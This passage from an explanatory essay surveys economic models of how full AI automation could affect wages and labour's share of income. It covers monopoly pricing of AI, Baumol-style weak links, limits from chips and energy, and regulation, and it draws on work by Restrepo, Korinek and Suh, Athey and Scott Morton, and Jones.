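This result differs from Korinek and Suh's because the two papers use different starting points. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no computers. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages are also the same with no automation as with full automation, but they are higher in between, when machines do some tasks and people are scarce in the rest. Today's workers are in that middle stage, so they have more to lose. Responding to Restrepo in *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also doubt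 that moving from partial to full automation would benefit workers.

Even under Restrepo's assumptions, labour's share of income shrinks towards zero because the number of machines keeps growing. The price of computing may not fall steadily. If computing is the main constraint, firms automate each job when a machine becomes cheaper than a person, and the price declines smoothly. If software is the main constraint, a breakthrough can suddenly give every existing machine a valuable new use, causing the price of computing to jump.

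### If one company sells the machines

Hanson, Korinek and Suh, and Restrepo all assume competition. Athey and Scott Morton's *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025) instead models a country that buys AI from a foreign monopolist. Firms in one part of the economy can use the AI to replace their less skilled workers, who then have to find jobs elsewhere. The monopolist charges each firm a fixed access fee and a usage fee, and typically sets them as high as it can without driving firms back to producing without AI.

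In the ten-worker example, a monopolist could charge nearly $400 an hour for each machine, even if it could build any number of them at a cost of $3 an hour each. As displaced people compete for other jobs, wages fall, and so does the cost of hiring people instead of using the machine. If the wage drops to $25, ten workers cost $250 an hour, so the monopolist can't charge more than that, though this is still over 80 times its cost.

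Athey and Scott Morton split the effect on living standards into three parts:

living standards with AI ÷ living standards without it = effect of lower production costs × effect of fewer firms × effect of changed national income

Suppose people spend 30% of their income on goods from the industry that adopts AI, and its production costs fall by 20%. That alone raises living standards by about 7%. If the fee for access to AI raises each firm's fixed costs by half, fewer firms can survive and customers have less choice. With an elasticity of substitution of 4 between firms' products, this lowers living standards by about 4%. If national income also falls by 5% because the fees go abroad, people end up about 2.5% worse off than without AI, despite the lower production costs.

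Competition would pass much of the savings from the machine's low cost on to customers. Under monopoly, displaced workers can lose pay while goods get only slightly cheaper. A regulator that caps only the usage fee may not help, because the monopolist can raise the access fee.

The assumption of a single seller fits the market for AI models in late 2026 poorly. It fits the market for advanced chips better, since Nvidia dominates that market. The results also depend on profits leaving the country. If the seller is based there, the country keeps that income, though it may go to only a few people.

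### Why automated output may take a smaller share of spending

In 1966 the economists William Baumol and William Bowen explained why the performing arts kept getting more expensive. A string quartet needs four players, as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker produces far more than before. As factories raise pay, orchestras must raise it too or lose musicians. Concerts then cost more relative to manufactured goods, although playing them takes no more work.

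The same effect could limit how much people spend on machine output. Suppose people divide their spending equally between automated output and personal care, which only people can provide. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, a 1% fall in the relative price of automated output leads people to buy about 0.5% more of it relative to care.

| Price of automated output relative to care | Quantity relative to care | Share of spending |
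|---|---|---|
| Starting price | Starting quantity | 50% |
| One-quarter | 2 times | 33% |
| One-hundredth | 10 times | 9% |

People get ten times as much automated output for each unit of care, but spend only 9% of their money on that output. A growing share of their spending goes to what machines can't do.

Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers have become vastly cheaper and more common since 1985, yet information technology's share of American output has stayed between roughly 3% and 4.5%. Jones also calculates that unlimited free software would make the United States only about 2% richer, because software is about 2% of the economy and other tasks would still limit production.

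He calls these other tasks weak links, and they may be small parts of a job that machines mostly do. Jones points out that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats human checking as a weak link and so disputes Restrepo's conclusion that output can simply grow with computing.

AI may not make personal services as expensive as Baumol's theory suggests. In his account, growing industries compete with orchestras for workers. Athey and Scott Morton argue that AI instead pushes people out of the industries that adopt it. If many of these workers look for jobs in care, pay there may fall. Care would then become cheaper too, so the price of automated output would fall less relative to the price of care.

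#### How long the weak links last

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, found that since 1950 machines in the American economy have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Better machines raised productivity mainly because they took over more tasks. If machines had been confined to the tasks they already did in 1950, 87% of the private sector's productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

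Jones and Tonetti then simulated future growth. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible in a real economy, but the result shows how much growth depends on removing the last weak links.

Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that economists and AI researchers disagree about growth largely because economists expect bottlenecks to seriously constrain it. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because Bayesian Investor expects automation sooner.

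Faster automation has two opposite effects on the price of machine time. Each newly automated task gives machines another use, which raises the price if they are scarce. Automating a task that was holding up production also helps people build chips and power stations faster, which lowers the price.

### Chips, energy and materials

The supply of machines would have to grow enormously to match human labour in the way Restrepo describes. He cites estimates of 10²¹ operations a second for all the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. On those figures, eight billion brains have 80,000 to 8 million times the capacity of all computers. If computing capacity doubled every year, it would match that of the brains in 16 to 23 years. This is a very rough guide, because the estimate of computing capacity dates from 2023 and a machine may need much less computing than a brain to do a particular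 job.

Thompson and colleagues doubt that such growth can continue. Performance per dollar for ordinary processors improved by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004, but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. GPUs kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have, and more efficient hardware contributed a further factor of 45. If both kinds of progress slow, more computing will require proportionally more money.

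If progress slowed, the cost of the ten-worker machine would stay near $3 instead of falling further. Competition could still keep the price close to that cost, so slower progress alone wouldn't push the price towards $400. The price would stay high for many years only if something stopped people from adding machines.

Chips and factories are unlikely to do this permanently, since people can build more of both. Energy and raw materials are harder to expand. If electricity makes up 11% of the machine's cost, as it does for Nvidia's GB200, a tenfold rise in the price of electricity increases the hourly cost from $3 to about $6. For the hourly cost to reach $400, electricity would have to become about 1,200 times as expensive. That could happen only if the power supply were almost impossible to expand and the machines' work were valuable enough to justify the price. The extra money would go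 mostly to the owners of power sources.

Korinek and Suh also simulate an economy in which a fixed resource, such as a mineral, receives 10% of income. Even if machines can never do every task, wages peak after about ten years and fall to the level of machine earnings after 25. The scarce resource lowers the return on further investment in machines, so automation eventually outpaces investment. Growth stops, and machines earn only an ordinary return.

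Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of energy, land and other scarce inputs. Korinek and Suh agree that automated research could raise output and wages, even after an earlier collapse. But they expect fixed resources to eventually limit research too, and their paper doesn't model the two effects together.

### Regulation and the demand for human work

Governments can raise or lower the price of machine time. Slow approval of power stations and data centres restricts supply and keeps the price high. Rules that reserve jobs for people reduce demand for machines, which lowers the price.

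Korinek and Suh discuss jobs that society may choose to keep human, such as those of judges, lawmakers and priests. In their 20-year scenario, a government could keep wages rising by slowing automation from about year 14. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would lose almost all of the output it could have had. Such rules may also become hard to defend. For example, people might object to human judges if AI judges were clearly fairer.

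Customers may want a person even where no rule requires one. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where spectators pay partly for human effort. In Hanson's model, services that only people can provide might account for 5% of output, compared with labour's original 25%. This smaller share would cut wages by 80% at first. Wages would then grow with the economy, which would double every 27 months, and would take about five and a half years to recover.

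Restrepo doubts that many services are safe from competition from machines. He imagines an AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly, never gets tired and is always available, and asks whether people would still insist on a human. He expects people to keep some jobs in fields such as hospitality and live entertainment, because growth doesn't depend on those jobs and machines have more valuable uses. But if pay in those jobs rose above the cost of the computing that could replace the workers, employers would switch to machines.

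That limit doesn't apply if no amount of computing can replace a person. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, a forum post, describes a related case in which an economy could produce without any workers, but more machines still raise wages because people and machines aren't perfect substitutes. Labour's share of income would be low even though each worker was well paid.

People may also remain cheaper for some work. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that, for tasks computer vision can already perform, employing people will still make economic sense for decades, even if the cost of automation halves every year. Token prices for a given level of performance have fallen faster than that, but tokens are only part of the cost of automating a job.

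### What current data can test

Chip rents and sellers' margins are the most direct evidence on supply and competition. The ten-worker machine can sell for up to 133 times its cost. The rents SpaceX charged small customers reached about eight times the cost of ownership in November 2026. If rents fall towards the cost of ownership as new data centres open, that will support the assumption that supply can expand. If they stay high for years despite heavy investment, something else must be limiting supply.

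Past data can also help estimate how easily machines substitute for people. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which supports their view that weak links matter. Their own record of which tasks were automated, and when, is less reliable because it came from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. Neither source can show how easy substitution will be when machines can do most tasks.

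Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate in *Resolving the automation paradox* that further automation would raise pay in all twelve industrialised countries they studied. They attribute 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in labour's share of output. These findings fit the early stage of Korinek and Suh's model, when automation makes people more productive, but they can't show when that stage will end.

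Pay in individual occupations offers an earlier test. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones notes that there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job. Jones expects pay to fall in jobs where machines can do everything, such as driving for Uber. If pay also falls in jobs where people still do essential tasks, weak links protect workers less than he expects.

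No current data can show whether human work has a maximum difficulty that machines will eventually reach, or whether harder tasks will always remain for people. Rising wages don't settle this question, because in Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario wages rise at first before collapsing. Surveys also can't reliably show how much people will pay for a human therapist or teacher once a machine is better in every other respect.
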